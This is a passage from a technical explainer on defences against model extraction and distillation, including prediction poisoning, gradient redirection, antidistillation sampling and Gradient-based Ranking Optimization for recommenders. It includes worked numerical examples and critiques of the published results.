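$$\min_{\theta}\;\big[\,T(\theta)-S(\theta,\phi^{*})\,\big]$$

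$$\text{where}\quad \phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\,S(\theta,\phi)$$

Here T is the target's loss on the correct answers, and S is the surrogate's loss, which measures how far its answers are from the target's. The first line gives the defender's goal, which is to keep T low and S high despite the attacker's training, shown in the second line.

Solving this exactly would require training a new surrogate to completion after every small change to the target. Defences such as prediction poisoning avoid that by considering only the surrogate's next training step. They use the defender's own student model in place of the unknown surrogate and compute how a given answer would change the student's weights. They alter each answer just before sending it and leave the target's weights unchanged.

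The formula measures the surrogate's loss against the target's answers rather than the correct ones. If the target gave wrong but consistent answers, the surrogate could easily learn them and have a low loss, but it would be useless. The papers on classifiers avoid this problem by measuring the surrogate's accuracy on real test images.

### Prediction poisoning

Write p_k for the probability that the target gives class k, and q_k for the altered probability that it returns. Write v_k for the gradient of the logarithm of the student's probability for class k, which is the direction in which the student's weights should move to make that class more likely. If the attacker trains with cross-entropy, one step on the true answer moves the weights along u, and one step on the altered answer moves them along a:

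$$u=\sum_k p_k v_k, \qquad a=\sum_k q_k v_k$$

Each class pulls the weights in its own direction, and the probabilities set the strength of each pull. Orekondy and colleagues choose the altered probabilities that make the angle between the two steps as large as possible:

$$\max_{q}\; \left\|\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k |q_k-p_k|\le\varepsilon$$

The altered probabilities must also add up to 1. The limit ε on the distortion can be anything from 0 to 2. At ε = 1, the defender may move up to half the total probability from some classes to others. An optional rule keeps the most likely class the same, so the target's accuracy doesn't change.

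This problem has many poor local solutions, so the method uses a shortcut:

1. Compute the pull of every class on the student, which takes one backward pass per class.
2. For each class, consider an answer that gives it 100%, and pick the one whose training step points furthest from the true step.
3. Blend the true answer with that one, going as far as the limit allows.

If p* is the answer picked in step 2, the blend is (1 − α)p + αp*, where α is the smaller of 1 and ε divided by the distance between p and p*. (The paper's pseudocode prints "max" here, which would ignore the limit.)

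A randomly initialised student that nobody had trained worked best. Orekondy and colleagues suspect that a network with a high loss gives clearer gradients.

### Gradient redirection

Prediction poisoning turns the surrogate away from the true step but doesn't control its new direction. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) lets the defender pick a direction z and push the surrogate along it. The defender maximises the inner product of a and z under the same limits as in prediction poisoning.

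This problem is much easier because each class now has a fixed value, c_k = v_k · z, which measures how far a step towards that class moves the student along z. Mazeika and colleagues prove that the best solution takes ε/2 of probability from the classes with the lowest values and gives all of it to the class with the highest. Finding it requires little more than sorting the classes.

It also saves computing time, because the defender can get all the values by differentiating the student's gradient a second time, without computing each class's pull. This takes about as much computation as three extra forward passes, however many classes there are.

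### An example with three classes

Suppose the target's answer for a photo is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% truck. The student has only two weights, and the training steps for cat, dog and truck are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) respectively. The true step is the sum of these weighted by their probabilities, (1.1, 0.1). With ε = 0.4, the defender may move 0.2 of probability between classes.

Prediction poisoning blends the answer towards truck because truck's pull points 140° away from the true step, compared with 130° for dog. For gradient redirection, if z points directly against the true step, the values are −2.2 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 1.2 for truck, so the method moves 0.2 of the probability from cat to truck. "Progress" in the table is how far the step goes in the true direction, as a share of how far the true step goes.

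| Answer | Cat | Dog | Truck | Step | Angle | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 70% | 20% | 10% | (1.10, 0.10) | 0° | 100% |
| Prediction poisoning | 54% | 16% | 30% | (0.63, −0.14) | 18° | 56% |
| Gradient redirection | 50% | 20% | 30% | (0.50, −0.10) | 17° | 44% |
| 0.2 moved from cat to dog | 50% | 40% | 10% | (0.50, 0.30) | 26° | 48% |

Cat remains the most probable class in every row, so a user who reads only the top class sees no change. The last row has a larger angle than prediction poisoning produced. The class whose pull points furthest away isn't always the best one to move towards when the defender can move the probabilities only part of the way. On real networks, Mazeika and colleagues found that redirection beat prediction poisoning on both the angle and the inner product.

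The true step differs from query to query, so pushes against it can cancel out. The full defence, GRAD², therefore sets z to a vector of ones for every query, which pushes every weight upwards. In the example, this would change the answer to 90% cat and 10% dog, which would help the attacker. But the harm has to build up over many queries, as the answers keep pushing the weights in the same unhelpful direction. In the experiments, coordinated pushes did more damage than uncoordinated ones.

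### Measured protection and its cost

Orekondy and colleagues gave the attacker 50,000 queries. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, prediction poisoning cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CUB200, which has photos of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target's fell by about two points. Random noise gave much less protection for the same loss of accuracy in the target.

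The surrogate still learns under this defence, but more slowly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, a distortion limit close to 1 rotated the surrogate's training steps by an average of 24.9°, even though the defender in that test knew the surrogate's exact weights. A step rotated by 25° still makes 91% of the progress of an undistorted step of the same length. The average angle passed 90°, beyond which training makes the surrogate worse, only at the maximum distortion of 2.

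Mazeika and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10 against an attacker whose queries resembled the target's training images. Without a defence, the attacker's copy misclassified 9.0% of the test images. The table gives the copy's error rate under each defence, first when the target loses one point of accuracy and then at two levels of average distortion.

| Defence | One point of accuracy | Distortion 0.1 | Distortion 0.5 |
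| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Prediction poisoning | 12.6% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| Gradient redirection | 16.4% | 9.5% | 15.5% |

Gradient redirection is clearly the best of the three, but at a distortion of 0.1 it adds only half a percentage point to the copy's error. A defender can change the probabilities a lot without changing the top class, so large distortions may barely reduce accuracy. If users rely on the probabilities, for example to decide when to trust the model, a one-point drop in accuracy understates the harm to them. A copy with an error of 16.4% is still right about five times in six.

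Mazeika and colleagues' redirection results also depend on training the student on the attacker's own queries, all of which the defender had received before the attacker began training. A real operator doesn't know which queries come from an attacker, so it would have to train the student on everyone's queries and keep updating it. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues treat the trade-off between protection and utility as a critical problem for extraction defences in general.

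### Attackers who ignore the probabilities

An attacker can ignore the probabilities and train only on the most likely class. Orekondy and colleagues found that this could restore the copy's full accuracy against the version of prediction poisoning that always keeps the top class, but that part of the protection remained when the defence could change the top class. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) presents an attack designed for targets that return only a label and also tests it against prediction poisoning.

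Mazeika and colleagues tried the same countermeasure against gradient redirection. It made the copied model worse at most settings of the defence, but better at the more aggressive settings.

If the attacker uses only the top class, the defence can protect the model only by returning a wrong top class. A defender who can't tell attackers from users risks sending those wrong answers to both.

### Defences that don't simulate an attacker

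Reverse Sigmoid, from *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), adds a fixed formula after the target's last layer. Its derivation assumes that the copy is already perfect and looks for the change in the answers that would most increase the copy's loss. The formula turns each probability p back into a raw score, multiplies the score by a constant γ, and turns it into a probability again:

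$$s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(p)\big), \qquad s^{-1}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With γ = 0.2, a probability of 70% becomes 54% and one of 10% becomes 39%. The layer uses these values to perturb the original probabilities. Different original probabilities can produce the same output, so an attacker can't recover them simply by inverting the formula.

Reverse Sigmoid usually leaves the top class unchanged but flattens the other probabilities. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, the target lost as much as one point of accuracy only when the average distortion exceeded 1. An attacker can defeat the defence by training on the top class alone, which also defeats the class-preserving version of prediction poisoning. The formula takes very little compute. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) builds on Reverse Sigmoid for small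 devices, to avoid running a second network that produces misleading answers.

*Undistillable* (2021) trains the target model itself as a "nasty teacher", a classifier that gets the top class right but spreads the remaining probability misleadingly. One term of the training loss keeps the cross-entropy on the correct classes low, and the other increases the KL divergence between the nasty teacher's probabilities and those of a second network. The defence adds computation only during training, so the finished model needs no extra processing when it answers.

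However, a student model can still learn from a teacher that differs from another network. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) introduced two methods that improved learning from a nasty teacher by up to 69%.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes a related method for language models, which calibrates a model to be easier or harder to distil by changing the sign of one setting. The undistillable versions of two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, scored about as well as the originals on the reported measures.

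### Antidistillation sampling for language models

A language model's written-out reasoning is valuable training data for a competitor. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) protects it by changing how the model picks each new token.

A student with weights ψ has loss ℓ(ψ) on the skill the defender wants to protect, such as solving maths problems. One small training step on a token x changes this loss in proportion to the inner product of ∇ℓ(ψ) and ∇log p_ψ(x). This inner product is the value c_k from gradient redirection, with the direction z chosen to make the student worse at maths.

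A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so computing a gradient for each would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues get all the values at once by comparing the student with a slightly worsened copy of it:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p_{\psi+\delta\nabla \ell}(x)-\log p_{\psi}(x)}{\delta}$$

Here δ is a small number. The defender computes the gradient of ℓ once and stores both versions of the student, so each new token costs two forward passes. The target then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

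$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_\theta(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

where τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. A token becomes more likely if making the student slightly worse at maths would also make the student more likely to write it.

In tests on maths problems, the target could keep about 70% accuracy while a surrogate trained on its reasoning did worse than it had before training. Raising the temperature, which makes token choice more random, had the same effect only after the target's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The student and the surrogate came from different model families, so the defender didn't need to know the attacker's architecture.

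Users would notice the defence at this strength. In one published example, the target model's output included "fiber" several times and described the model as a service for XML requests before giving a correct solution to the problem.

Two papers from 2026 tested the method against more capable attackers. One of them, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), let the attacker clean up the collected text, query more often or use another feature of the interface. These attackers recovered much of the lost accuracy, and in some settings nearly all of it.

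Libon and colleagues also argue that a low query limit is hard to justify, because the defence makes the target wrong more often and honest users then have to ask again. An operator that lets them ask again must allow an attacker the same number of queries. They found that later defences for language models, which rewrite the reasoning after it is generated or fine-tune the target, had mostly been tested only against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

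In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) let the attacker continue training after distillation, with rewards for correct answers. This almost eliminated the damage from antidistillation sampling at low and moderate settings. The damage lasted only at a setting that ruined the target's own answers.

That recovery relies on problems whose answers the attacker can check. For a recommender, the nearest equivalent would probably be further training on what real users chose. A data-free attacker has no such records, but an attacker with a small sample of real histories might repair a poisoned copy this way.

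### Why these methods don't carry over to ranked lists

Zhang and Chen point out that Reverse Sigmoid and prediction poisoning assume the attacker sees class probabilities. A recommender returns only a ranked list. If the defender changes the scores but not the order, the attacker receives the same list and the defence has no effect. An attacker of a classifier would have to choose to ignore the probabilities to avoid these defences in the same way. A defence for recommenders therefore has to change which items appear and where.

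A ranked list can only change in whole steps, because an item can't move a hundredth of a place the way a classifier can move 1% of probability from cat to dog. The student's loss therefore has no gradient with respect to the list. Prediction poisoning tries every extreme answer, which is possible for a classifier with three classes because it has only three such answers, but there are far too many possible top-100 lists to try. Zhang and Chen get around this by rewriting the list as a swap matrix, a table of zeros and ones for which they can compute gradients. Antidistillation sampling also produces discrete output, but it works by shifting the probabilities from which the model samples, and a recommender usually sorts its scores instead of sampling.

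Users also rely on the order. A classifier can keep its top class and distort only the classes that few people read, but a recommender's users read down the list. Moving the item a user wants down even one place lowers NDCG, and moving it from tenth place to eleventh turns a hit at K = 10 into a miss. A defence can change the lower part of a long list more freely, since few users would notice if the 60th and 80th items changed places, while the attacker's pairwise loss gives those positions as much weight as the top ones. An operator that returns only ten items doesn't have this option.

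## How Gradient-based Ranking Optimization trains a recommender that is hard to copy

Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO) builds its defence into the target model's weights during training. The operator then returns the model's lists unaltered, so the defence adds no work per request. The nasty teacher from *Undistillable* also builds its defence in during training, but for classifiers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call GRO the first defence against extraction built for recommenders. They say it can protect any recommender, though they describe and test it only on sequential ones.

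One round of training goes as follows:

1. The target ranks the catalogue for a user's history and produces a top-k list.
2. The defender measures how badly the scores of a second network, the student model, fit that list.
3. From the student's loss, the defender works out which changes to the list would make the fit worse.
4. The target takes a training step towards those changes, and also towards predicting what the user really chose.
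5. The student takes a training step towards the target's list.

### The student model

The student stands in for the attacker's surrogate model, which the defender can't see. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the student the same architecture as the target, which is the worst case for the defender. The student learns from top-k lists with the same pairwise loss that attackers use.

GRO's student training differs from the attack in two small ways. GRO draws negatives from outside the top-k list, while Yue and colleagues draw them from the whole catalogue, so on MovieLens-1M about three of an attacker's 100 negatives would be films on the list. The second difference, which may matter more, is that the student trains only on the real histories that the target learns from, while the surrogate trains only on fake ones.

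### Writing a ranked list as a matrix

To get a gradient for the list, GRO represents it as a swap matrix A, with one row for each of the k positions and one column for each of the N items in the catalogue. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if item j is at position i, and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, the catalogue has six items and the target's list is 1, 2, 3, so

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

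Multiplying A by the column of item numbers (1, 2, …, 6) gives back the list. Multiplying it by the student's column of scores S gives the student's scores in the target's order. With S = (2.2, 1.5, 1.8, 0.4, 1.9, 0.5), the product z = AS is (2.2, 1.5, 1.8). The pairwise loss then becomes

$$L_{\text{student}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\;z_{i+1}-z_i+m_1)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\;n_i-z_i+m_2)$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the margins for order and membership, written λ₁ and λ₂ earlier, and n₁, …, nₖ are the student's scores for the negatives. The loss has the same value as before, 2.2 in the example. But A now appears in the formula as a table of numbers, so the defender can calculate how the loss would change if one of those numbers rose slightly.

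### Finding the changes that hurt the student

The loss depends on A only through the position scores z, so the first step is to find the slope at each position, which is how fast the loss changes as that position's score rises. In the example, only the comparisons of item 2 over item 3 and item 2 over item 5 miss their margins. Raising the score at the second position would reduce both shortfalls, so the slope there is −2. Raising the score at the third position would increase the first shortfall, so the slope there is +1. The slope at the first position is 0.

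Each entry of the gradient is the slope of its row multiplied by the student's score for the item in its column.

| Position | Slope | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | −2 | −4.4 | −3.0 | −3.6 | −0.8 | −3.8 | −1.0 |
| Third | +1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

GRO builds a new matrix, A′, by putting a 1 at the largest entry of each row and 0 everywhere else. In the example, the first row has a tie for the largest entry, which is broken in favor of item 1. The largest entry is for item 4 in the second row and item 1 in the third. A′ therefore represents the list 1, 4, 1.

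If the student had to fit that list with the same negatives, its loss would be 4.8 instead of 2.2. The comparison between second and third place would contribute 2.3 of this, because the student scores item 1 far above item 4. The comparison between item 4 and the negative in second place would contribute the other 2.5.

The right rule is to take the largest gradient in each row whatever its sign, as the paper's detailed description does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead explain the choice by the sign, since changing an entry from 0 to 1 should raise the loss if its gradient is positive, and in their introduction they refer to the largest positive gradients. But putting item 4 in second place also takes item 2 out of it, so the change in loss depends on the difference between their gradients. In the second row of the table these are −0.8 and −3.0, so the swap raises the loss by 2.2 even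 though the row has no positive gradient. Adding the same constant to all the student's scores could also flip the signs without changing any ranking or which gradient is largest in any row.

### The swap loss

The target can't simply copy A′. In the example, item 1 would have to stand in two places at once. Even a valid A′ could be so far from the original ranking that real users would get poor recommendations. GRO therefore adds a loss that only nudges the target's scores in the direction of A′:

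$$L_{\text{swap}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\big(0,\;(A_i-A'_i)\,S_{\text{target}}+m_{\text{swap}}\big)$$

Aᵢ and A′ᵢ are the i-th rows of the two matrices, S_target is the target's column of scores, and m_swap is another margin. The product in each row is the target's score for the item now at position i, minus its score for the item that A′ puts there. A row adds to the loss until the item from A′ outscores the current one by m_swap.

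Suppose the target scores the six items 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.7, and the margin is zero. In the first row, both matrices have item 1, so the difference is zero. In the second row, item 2 scores higher than item 4, and the difference is 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.4. In the third row, item 3 scores lower than item 1, so the difference is 2.1 − 3.0 = −0.9 and the row adds nothing to the loss. The swap loss is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

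Training on this loss alone would lower item 2's score and raise item 4's by equal amounts, so item 3 would move into second place before item 4 caught up. But if item 4's score alone changed, rising to 2.7, the target's list would become 1, 4, 2. The student's loss on that list, with the same negatives, is 4.1, which is less than the 4.8 for A′ because item 1 can't hold both first and third place.

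### The joint objective

GRO trains both networks on the sum

$$L=L_{\text{target}}+L_{\text{student}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{swap}}$$

L_target is the target's ordinary training loss, usually the cross-entropy on the item the user chose, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

L_student has a plus sign, although the two-level problem subtracts the surrogate's loss, because it trains only the student. The target produces its list by sorting, and no gradient passes back through a sort, so L_student doesn't change the target's weights. If the defender treats A and A′ as constants, L_swap trains only the target. The student therefore learns to copy the target as well as it can, and only L_swap trains the target to resist copying. L_student is a sum of up to 199 comparisons for a top-100 list, but its size affects only how fast the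 student learns.

Written out for one batch, a training step looks like this:

```
for each history x in the batch, with true next item y:
    S_target  = target(x)                  # one score per item
    list      = k best items by S_target
    A         = zeros(k, N);  A[i, list[i]] = 1 for i = 1..k

    S         = student(x)                 # one score per item
    z         = A · S
    n         = S at k random items outside the list
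    L_student = sum over i < k of  max(0, z[i+1] − z[i] + m1)
              + sum over i ≤ k of  max(0, n[i] − z[i] + m2)

    G         = gradient of L_student with respect to A
    A_new     = zeros(k, N);  A_new[i, argmax of G[i]] = 1 for i = 1..k

    L_swap    = mean over i of  max(0, (A[i] − A_new[i]) · S_target + m_swap)
    L_target  = cross_entropy(S_target, y)

L = batch average of  L_target + L_student + λ · L_swap
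hold A and A_new fixed; update both networks by the gradient of L
```

The example also shows how a target can follow the swap loss without losing the item a user wants. Suppose the user chose item 2. A softmax over the target's six scores gives item 2 a probability of 28% and item 4 a probability of 2.6%. Cross-entropy pushes the chosen item's score up with a force of 1 minus its probability, or 0.72. It pushes every other item's score down with a force equal to that item's probability, or 0.026 for item 4. The swap loss pushes item 2 down and item 4 up, each with a force of λ/3.

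Item 2's score still rises at all four values of λ. Item 4's score falls when λ is 0.001 or 0.01 and rises when it is 0.1 or 1. Raising an unlikely item's score barely increases cross-entropy, so the swap loss can rearrange the items a user didn't choose without increasing L_target much. But nobody knows in advance which items a new user will choose, so the rearrangement may push down the one the user would have picked.

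### Training in two stages

Computing the gradients makes training slow, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues first train the target to convergence without GRO. They then add the student and the swap loss and continue until the target converges again. Another plausible benefit of this order is that the swap loss starts from a ranking that already serves users well.

The matrices use a lot of memory. For MovieLens-20M, with 18,345 films and lists of 100, A has 1.8 million entries for each history, or 235 million for a batch of 128, and nearly all of them are zeros.

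### At most two items, apart from ties

The rest of the analysis derives consequences of the published formulas that Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't discuss. Their released code may handle some details differently.

Write gᵢ for the slope at position i and Sⱼ for the student's score for item j. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{student}}}{\partial A_{ij}}=g_i\,S_j$$

Every row is the same list of student scores multiplied by a single number. The largest entry of a row therefore depends only on the sign of the slope:

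| Slope | What the loss calls for | Item named in A′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 or −1 | A higher student score at this position | The student's lowest-scored item |
| 0 | No change, or two pushes that cancel | None, because all items tie |
| +1 | A lower student score at this position | The student's highest-scored item |

Apart from rows that tie, A′ selects at most two different items, however long the list is. These are the items the student scores highest and lowest in the entire catalogue. An illustration by Zhang, Chen and colleagues fits this pattern, with the same item selected in the first, second and fourth rows. They treat such repeats as a complication, but a list of 100 with few ties must consist almost entirely of repeats.

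The slope at the first position can't be positive, because no item ranks above it. So unless that row ties, A′ always puts the student's lowest-scored item at the top of the list. On MovieLens-1M, this is the film the student ranks 3,416th for that user. Only the ordinary training loss and a small λ keep the target from ranking it first.

The formulas don't specify how to break ties. A row ties when the student meets all its margins at that position, so ties become more common as the student improves. Software often returns the first item among those sharing the maximum, which would select item 1 in every tied row. The swap loss would then push this arbitrary item up every user's list, a pattern that is easy to copy. Keeping the current item in tied rows, as in the example, would avoid this.

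For each history, the defender could calculate the swap loss without the matrices, using only the k slopes and the item numbers of the student's highest- and lowest-scored items. This would give the same result except in the tied rows and save nearly all the memory.

It also means that A′ contains little information about how the whole list should change. A surrogate has to learn the order of 100 items, but GRO's signal for one history only pulls two items up to various places. A richer signal can come only from the sequence of training steps, as the student's highest- and lowest-scored items change during training and differ between histories.

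### A higher loss, but not always the highest

Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that the student's loss "will be maximized" if the target outputs A′. The formulas support a weaker claim. With the student's scores and the negatives held fixed, the loss is a sum of hinge terms and therefore convex in A, meaning that its graph never falls below a tangent. Writing aᵢ and a′ᵢ for the items that A and A′ put at position i, this gives

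$$L(A')\;\ge\;L(A)+\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i\,\big(S_{a'_i}-S_{a_i}\big)\;\ge\;L(A)$$

The second step holds because a′ᵢ is the largest entry in its row, so no term of the sum can be negative. Switching from A to A′ therefore never lowers the student's loss. In the example, the sum is 0 + 2.2 + 0.4, and adding it to the original 2.2 gives exactly the new loss of 4.8, because the same comparisons miss their margins before and after the switch.

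But 4.8 isn't the maximum loss. With the same negatives, the list 4, 4, 1 gives 6.3, and 4, 6, 1, which repeats no item, gives 6.2. The gradient misses these lists because item 1 comfortably meets both of its margins at the first position, so the slope there is zero even though a much lower score would break both margins. This is a general weakness of planning a large change from the slope at one point.

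The guarantee also covers only A′. The target has to return a valid list, so the items that A′ displaces take other positions in it. In the example, item 2 moved down to third place, which reduced the damage from 4.8 to 4.1.

### What a swap loss of zero guarantees

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a lemma about where the items of A′ end up in the target's list, assuming that m_swap is zero and that training has brought the swap loss to zero. An item that first appears in A′ at position i ends up at position i of the target's list. Other items, mostly from the original list, fill the gaps left by repeats. From this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the swap loss makes the target learn the new order while preserving as much as possible of the old one.

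A swap loss of zero only requires the target to score a′ᵢ at least as high as aᵢ, so a′ᵢ must be at position i or higher. If A′ has no repeats, this fixes every position. The first item must be first. The second must be in the top two, and first place is taken, so it is second, and so on.

After a repeat, the argument breaks down. Take an A′ of x, x, y and a target whose list is x, y, z. The swap loss is zero:

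- In the first row, both matrices name x.
- In the second row, x has to score at least as high as y, and it does.
- In the third row, y has to score at least as high as z, and it does.

Item y first appears in the third row of A′, so by the lemma it should be third, but it is second. The published proof deals only with the first two rows, so it doesn't cover this case.

GRO can produce this A′. Suppose the student scores x, y and z at 0.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and the three negatives at 0.3, 1.5 and 0.5. Every other item scores between 0.1 and 2.0. With margins of 0.5 and 1.0, the slopes for x, y and z are −2, −1 and +1. The first two rows therefore point to x, the student's lowest-scored item, and the third points to y, its highest.

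Only two items appear in the untied rows of A′, so one must repeat by the third such row. If few rows tie, we can therefore learn almost nothing about a top-100 list from the lemma. The swap loss reaches zero once each of the two items ranks at or above the first row in which it appears, and the other 98 can keep their order. This helps explain how GRO can preserve a target's utility, and it also means that a converged target may differ much less from the original than A′ does.

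In practice, the swap loss may not reach zero. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, it ended near 0.001 on Steam, 0.1 on MovieLens-1M and 1 on MovieLens-20M. A margin m_swap above zero would keep the loss positive anyway. No item outscores the one at the top of the list, so the first row always contributes at least m_swap.

### A fixed student and a retrained copy

The analysis above assumes that the student's weights stay fixed while the list changes, but an attacker's surrogate trains on the changed lists. In the example, the student's loss rose to 4.1 when the target returned items 1, 4 and 2, in that order. A copy that learns to score item 1 at 3.0, item 4 at 2.4, item 2 at 1.8 and everything else at 0.8 or less has a loss of zero. It makes the same recommendations as the defended target, so it is just as useful.

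The same holds for the whole model, because a surrogate with the target's architecture could in principle end up with the target's own weights. It would then return every list correctly and, with its scores scaled up enough, would also meet every margin. The lowest loss a surrogate can reach is therefore close to zero however GRO changes the target's weights. The defender is supposed to maximise this lowest loss, so it has nothing to gain from the two-level problem taken literally.

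Mori, Nitanda and Takeda (2021), in *BODAME*, study this situation for models that return numbers or class probabilities. Their defender keeps the true model f private and publishes a replacement g, chosen to solve

$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f,h)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad h=\arg\min_{h'}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(g,h')\big],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f,g)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Q is the distribution of real users' inputs, P is the distribution of the attacker's queries, h is the attacker's fully trained copy and ℓ measures the distance between two answers. Mori and colleagues allow three distance measures, which the formula merges into one. The last condition keeps the replacement close to the true model for real users. Unlike GRO's two-level problem, this one compares the copy with the true model rather than with the altered answers, so a copy that faithfully learns wrong answers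 counts as a success for the defender.

Two theorems cover the extreme cases. In the first, the attacker's queries cover the same inputs as the users', and the copy comes from the same family of models as the replacement. The best copy then equals the replacement, so it is within ε of the true model and the defence fails. The second theorem concerns a regression problem with a single input, where the attacker's queries and the users' inputs don't overlap. The defender can then publish a model that is accurate for users but wrong enough on the attacker's queries to make the copy's error as large as the defender likes.

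The first theorem doesn't apply directly to GRO, because a pairwise loss on ranked lists isn't a distance between two answers. It also assumes that the attacker finds the best copy, which would take far more than a few thousand histories. But it indicates that GRO can protect the target only if the attacker's histories differ from real ones, there are too few of them, or training stops at a poor copy. Plausibly, the swap loss lifts odd items into lists in ways that fit no broad pattern. The target learns these placements from all its training histories, and a surrogate that sees only a sample of them can't infer the rest.

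GRO makes little deliberate use of the difference between fake and real histories, which is the defender's best opportunity according to the second theorem. Because the student trains on real histories, the swap loss changes the lists that real users see. A defender could generate fake histories from the target, as an attacker would, and apply the swap loss to those instead. For image classifiers, Mazeika and colleagues found that training the stand-in network on the attacker's queries strengthened the defence. Using fake histories in GRO would be less effective against attackers whose own fake histories resemble real ones.

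Mori and colleagues can fully account for the attacker's retraining in kernel models, because a formula gives the weights of the finished copy. No such formula exists for transformers. For kernel models, the defender substitutes the formula into the problem, and an efficient algorithm finds the best replacement, but the defender must know the attacker's queries, loss and settings.

GRO's student keeps training, but each update to the target uses the student's current state and doesn't account for how the student will respond. The target may rank item 4 higher, the student may learn this, and the target may then rank item 6 higher instead. When training stops, the target no longer changes, and an attacker can train a new surrogate on it for as long as they like.

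Whether damage planned on a stand-in carries over to the attacker's network is partly an empirical question. Mazeika and colleagues noted that nobody had answered it for classifiers, and found that the damage does carry over. They also got a stronger defence by stopping the stand-in's training after 10 passes through the data, while the attacker's copy trained for 50. Stopping early might also help GRO, because a stand-in that meets all its margins yields only ties. Zhang, Chen and colleagues train theirs until convergence and don't report stopping early.

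Attackers who plan data poisoning on one fixed surrogate face the same difficulty. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) calls the attack's transfer to other models uncertain and largely uncontrolled. Its method searches near the surrogate for the model on which the attack works worst, and plans the attack against that model. GRO uses a single student, whereas the equivalent approach would search for the nearby student that the altered lists hurt least.

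### Why repeating a query doesn't help the attacker

An operator could also protect the target by adding fresh random noise to its scores before each answer, but an attacker can remove much of this noise by repeating the same query. In the example, the target scores item 1 at 3.0 and item 2 at 2.6. If the operator adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, item 1 ranks above item 2 in only 61% of answers. But if the attacker sends the same history 101 times and takes the majority order, that order is right about 99% of the time.

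The attacker may not need to repeat queries, because a surrogate learns from many overlapping histories and random errors partly cancel out during training. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that two defences based on perturbing inputs or outputs did little to protect image classifiers that return only a label. In most cases, the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%. The noise may have averaged out, or it may have been too weak.

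Shuffling the whole list at random is harsher, because an attacker cannot recover the order by averaging answers. But every answer still reveals which 100 items are on the list, and users lose the order too.

GRO changes the model's weights instead of adding noise to its output, so the same history always returns the same list. Repeating a query would give an attacker no new information, and the operator's server has no unaltered list to recover.

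However, consistent answers are also the easiest to learn. An attacker who can't average GRO's changes away can still copy them, given enough varied histories. Querying new histories should therefore help the attacker more than repeating old ones. Jandial and colleagues showed that the nasty teacher has the same weakness.

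## What the experiments on Gradient-based Ranking Optimization show

The main evidence for GRO comes from its designers, Zhang and Chen. They trained a BERT4Rec target on each of three datasets (MovieLens-1M, MovieLens-20M and Steam), then copied each target with the autoregressive attack of Yue and colleagues, using 3,000 fake histories and top-100 lists. The surrogate was a BERT4Rec in the main test and a NARM in another. Zhang and Chen computed all HR and NDCG scores by ranking the true item against the whole catalogue.

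The experiments compared GRO with leaving the target undefended, returning each 100-item list in random order, and returning each list in reverse. Users would also get the shuffled or reversed lists, so both defences reduce the target's utility.

### How the copies performed

Zhang and Chen present these results in charts and describe them mostly in words. On both MovieLens datasets, the surrogate made the worst recommendations when its target was trained with GRO. On Steam, surrogates trained on shuffled or reversed lists did about as well as their targets or better, while GRO made the surrogate much worse.

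The pattern was similar when the surrogate was a NARM, even though the student was still a BERT4Rec. This is good evidence for GRO, because the damage carried over to an architecture that the defender hadn't simulated.

Zhang and Chen also varied the query budget on MovieLens-1M. With 1,000 histories, reversing the lists hurt the copy about as much as GRO did, but it hurt users far more. With 5,000 histories, GRO still protected the target, but reversal no longer did. That is odd, because a copy that learned the reversed lists perfectly would put the target's 100th-ranked item first, so more data should make its top recommendations worse. Perhaps the copies learn more from which items are on a list than from their order.

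The results don't include Agreement@K, so it is unclear how the defence works when it succeeds. A copy might recommend badly because it failed to learn the target's lists, or because it learned them well but the lists themselves had become worse. Comparing the copy's lists with those of the defended target would help distinguish these explanations.

### What users lose

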